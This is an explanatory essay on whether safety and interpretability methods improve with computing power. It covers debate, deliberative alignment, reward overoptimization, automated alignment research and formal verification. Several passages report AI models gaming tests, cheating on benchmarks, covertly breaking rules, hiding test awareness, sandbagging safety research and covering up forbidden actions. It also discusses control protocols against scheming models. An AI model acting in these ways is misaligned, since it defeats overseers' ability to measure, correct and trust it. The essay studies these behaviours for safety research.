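In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, responds to the sceptics one at a time, including those who cite Sutton. He thinks that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect everything in them. Biologists have not given up, so he sees no reason for AI researchers to. That is a good argument for trying, though being able to inspect every number in a network has not so far made the numbers easy to interpret.

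He argues that engineers need theory, citing structural engineers' need for models of wind. He also argues that interpretability sometimes leads to improvements. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for seeing inside image networks to design a better one. Later, researchers found a mechanism in language models called an induction head, which continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. This discovery led to better designs for a rival type of network.

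The objection from the bitter lesson is that improvements based on interpretability amount to human knowledge about how a network should work, so scaling will overtake them like any other built-in knowledge. Potts rejects the premise, using the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Early transformers gave each position in the text its own code, which works badly for texts longer than any in training. Researchers studied the problem and found codes that scale better. These helped make today's very long inputs possible, which scaling up the old design alone would not have done.

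This reply is sound within its limits, and Sutton could accept it, because researchers used their understanding to improve a general method without building knowledge of language into the network. But Potts admits he is counting this as interpretability "in a broad sense". It involved none of the detailed reverse-engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott attack, so it is little evidence of whether that approach will succeed.

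Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

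The slightly later Sonnet 4.5 audit probably comes closest to the story he was missing. The tests had stopped working in just the way he feared, and were partly repaired by using the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders were not essential to this, since they did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025 Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would reliably reveal a model's problems. He bet that such a scan would arrive within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. To that end, the company's interpretability team had long tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour.

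In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from that programme. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Investigators also need to understand real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. They want to know what was happening inside the model at the time, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

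Translating internal activity into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the model. The first receives internal values and writes a plain-language description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the values. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reproduction is close, so the first copy learns to include the information needed to reproduce the values. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

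Nothing in this training directly rewards truth or clarity, so a description might contain a false detail and still help the second copy. Fraser-Taliente's group therefore checked its main findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Very little time remains to meet the 2027 target.

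### Complex, but perhaps not irredeemably

Anthropic's change of method supports Sutton's first moral better than his second. With SAEs, researchers decided in advance that an explanation should be a short list of active concepts. With the newer tool, they train a general system to find its own descriptions, which became more informative as training went on. Sutton would predict this kind of replacement, but it happened in the tools for studying networks rather than in the networks themselves.

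The tool is poor evidence, though, that a network's contents are beyond understanding. If they were, English descriptions should not help anyone reconstruct them, and a linear probe should not have found harmful intent so easily. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks contain much understandable structure but nobody has found a short account of the whole. None of these studies reports the tidy division into beliefs and utilities that theories of ideal agents begin with. But a few disappointing years with one technique can't establish "irredeemably", which is a prediction about all future research.

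Sutton's second moral still largely holds as advice to designers. The adding network learned its circle without anyone designing it. Even if Cammarata's catalogue of neurons is accurate, that wouldn't mean engineers should write those 33 million words into the next model by hand.

The drawback of the new approach for safety is that the translator is itself a large trained network. An engineer could check the formula for clock arithmetic line by line, but has to judge a translation by whether it agrees with other evidence. If the model and its translator share a blind spot because one began as a copy of the other, the translation may read well but omit something important.

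## Alignment methods that improve with more computation

If general methods outperform others because they improve with more compute, safety methods may have to improve with it too. Jesse Hoogland, director of the research group Timaeus, drew this conclusion in a May 2025 post, *The Sweet Lesson*.

If 50 people can read 10,000 of an AI system's transcripts a week, they cover a tenth of its work when it produces 100,000 a week, but only a hundredth when it produces a million. An AI monitor can keep up if its share of the computing power stays constant. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* similarly proposes devoting a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to safety research, monitoring and mitigation.

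Hoogland calls his conclusion a corollary of the bitter lesson, which overstates the connection a little. Sutton's cases are all about capability, so they can't show that any safety methods improve with more computation.

### What a method converges to

Hoogland lists six research directions meant to improve with more compute. In AI control, one team designs safeguards against a scheming model and another attacks them. A longer contest should give a better estimate of how likely a real schemer would be to succeed. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and its estimate should approach the correct value as it computes for longer. The other four directions are debate, deliberative alignment and two kinds of interpretability research.

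More compute helps only if the method converges to something safe. Averaging more readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees high gives a steadier answer that is still two degrees too high. Hoogland therefore adopts a division of labour from Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method. Theorists work out what a method would converge to with enough compute and data, and experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold, such as whether training has converged.

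Logical induction was an answer to a similar question about an ideal reasoner. Hoogland thinks theorists can now study the limits of the methods developers already use, instead of listing the properties an ideal agent should have, because they know roughly what kinds of systems AGI might consist of. He would keep both approaches, since scaling might bring developers close to those limits with little warning.

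One reader asked what was new here, since researchers already spoke of "scalable" alignment. Someone replied in the comments that scalable oversight means extending human supervision to systems more capable than people. Methods for doing that often improve with compute, but researchers had seldom explicitly required them to.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers. A person with less knowledge or time decides which system wins, and training rewards the winner.

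Suppose the judge wants to know how many trees grow in a forest of 1,024 plots but has time to count only one plot. One debater claims 51,200 trees, with 25,000 in the northern half and 26,200 in the southern half. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, so the other debater challenges that half. The first debater splits that half again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single plot, which the judge counts. Doubling the size of the forest adds only one round.

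Irving's group proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025). Polynomial time means roughly that the work grows as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is a much larger class of problems, which a computer can solve with modest memory but perhaps only after an astronomically long time. Longer debates can settle harder questions, so debate appears on Hoogland's list.

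In the original debate experiment, the judge was a small network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the best, so extra compute helped in this setting. But the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that later tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over having a single AI adviser.

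*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for each judge's prior beliefs. People corrected their mistakes, and those who began with less confidence benefited more. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study in which oversight by weak judges broke down once the capability gap became too large, which is a serious problem for a method meant for very large gaps.

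Debate also fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI saw this happen in 2020 when people debated physics questions. In the forest example, suppose one plot's figure is false and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge at each of the ten steps. The chance of reaching the false plot is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

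*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the prover-estimator protocol of Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues as progress on this problem. The protocol lets the honest debater give each claim a probability instead of locating the flaw. If each of the 1,024 figures has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. But few judges can tell a 99.9% claim from a certain one, so the protocol's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences.

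These proofs describe the best possible play, which training may never produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that theorists should focus on what the debaters learn. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even a debater who leads the judge to the right answer can frame true evidence to influence the judge's later decisions.

### Deliberative alignment

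OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024, in work led by Melody Guan. It teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains the model to reason about that text before answering. Training has four steps:

1. Researchers put the relevant part of the policy into the prompt, and the model reasons about it while answering a request.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the answers and discards the bad ones.
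3. Researchers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. The model practises on further requests, and the grader's scores serve as rewards.

People write the policy and computers generate the example answers, so training can use as many examples as the computers can produce. OpenAI's o1 model, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) much better than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Giving o1 more time to reason further improved its resistance to jailbreaks but hardly changed its scores on easier safety tests.

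In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied the method to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. After training on principles against such behaviour, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

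Hoogland wants theorists to find out whether a model trained this way absorbs the policy or learns shortcuts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, which suggests that the training doesn't fully replace what the model learned earlier.

### Optimising a score too far

Scaling improves performance on whatever developers measure. They usually measure the quality of answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied what happens when a system optimises a reward model's score too hard.

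People's true preferences are expensive to measure, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for them. Smaller "proxy" models learned from its choices. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each question, and the proxy picked its favourite. As *n* grew, the proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. The true score followed the curve

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

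where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For large *n*, *d*² is close to ln *n* − 1. With invented values of *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2, and a proxy score of 0.8*d*, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 24 million | 4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

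The answer with the highest proxy score may be very good, or its score may be far too high. A wider search finds more of these overrated answers. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with ln *d* in place of the second *d*.

A reader of *The Sweet Lesson* pointed to a more encouraging result in the study, that the two scores separated less when the proxy was larger and trained on more data. Using more compute for the evaluator can therefore offset some of the damage from using more compute for optimisation, and a safety method needs its evaluator to improve along with the system it evaluates.

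Stronger models can also exploit a test deliberately. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses programming tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases in one version of the benchmark, and more capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The card warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

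### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A safety score may also rise only because the model is more capable. Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper "Safetywashing", their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gave each of dozens of language models a capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Results on around half of the safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated closely with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

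The study's results on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show that the choice of measure matters. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. Lower is better, so B looks safer, but only because it is right more often. In the study, Brier scores tracked capability closely, but a measure that better isolates calibration did not.

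A strong correlation means that a laboratory can't credit an improvement to its safety research, though people still benefit from a more truthful model. Ren's group wanted safety researchers to work on problems that scaling doesn't already solve. Hoogland agrees, and says his own point is about what the solutions should look like.

In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being wrong. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that newer models are better aligned on several measures. Both findings can be true, because developers also changed how they trained the newer models. The post calls for ways to use compute to improve honesty, monitoring and adherence to users' intentions. It describes developers'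 current ability to use models to monitor other models as very good news, but this depends on models not scheming or colluding to any significant extent.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Developers can also spend compute on safety by having AI agents do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The work was part of a fellowship at Anthropic.

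For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It then received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero if it closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no improvement on a third.

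Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on. Their methods also worked on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while people closed 20%.

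Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' top method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

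Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. This resembles AlphaGo Zero, which did better without human games, but these agents still drew on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach published in 2023. In a single trial, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents' methods grew more complicated during each run, but complicated methods did little or no better than simpler ones from the same stage.

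In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise that score, which is when overoptimization occurs. Monitoring of the main experiments flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of those, an agent had rerun the same training to get a higher score by chance.

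These results depend on having a benchmark. So does an earlier result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies evaluation as a central difficulty and adds that an automated researcher might be scheming. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen GPT-6 Astra covertly underperform on tasks framed as safety research. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* doubts that an AI scientist could solve alignment with one brilliant idea, because safety needs many layers of defence and companies will have deployed powerful agents widely by then.

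### Judging research without a score

Many questions in alignment have no benchmark, so someone has to decide which proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

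The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The experts' preferences are also an uncertain measure of good research, since human agreement was only 53% before discussion and filtering.

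Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The margin of error is too wide to rank the models, but these results provide no evidence that judgement improves with general capability. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

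Models do much better when they can learn from experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts research problems in AI development and measured how efficiently they used computing power to reach a given score. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so only the choice of experiments differed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Both benchmarks test "research taste", but in *TasteVal* the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while in *TASTE* it gets no results that could show it has picked a poor proposal. Scaling will probably help first with the parts of alignment research where, as in *TasteVal*, models get feedback from experiments.

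### Machine-checked proofs of software

Scaled-up general methods have revived formal verification, an approach that the bitter lesson might seem to count against. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so, and a small program checks every step of the proof. The method is old and rigorous but was too slow for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

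Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) described proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some before the proofs would work.

Programmers normally look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes. A proof covers all of them, while testing them at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

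The following month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of the proofs shows that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

Proof writing avoids most of the trouble with reward models because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however hard the AI system searches. More compute therefore produces more proofs without making them less reliable. The human-readable structure is in the statement to be proved. Search and learning produce the proof, which nobody has to read.

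A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they assume a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. They show that these programs finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing a built-in check. A library that calculates the wrong answer without crashing could still pass, and the proofs don't cover other ways of calling the library or faults in the physical chip.

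Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also wary. Although he is very optimistic about the field, hearing that someone has formally verified a system doesn't fill him with confidence, because verified systems can still have bugs.

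These proofs could make it harder for an AI agent to break out of a test environment through a memory error, but they don't cover the behaviour of a neural network or stop an agent from misusing access it already has. Guaranteed-safe AI designs would need the same kind of proof plus a specification of harm, which is the harder part to write.
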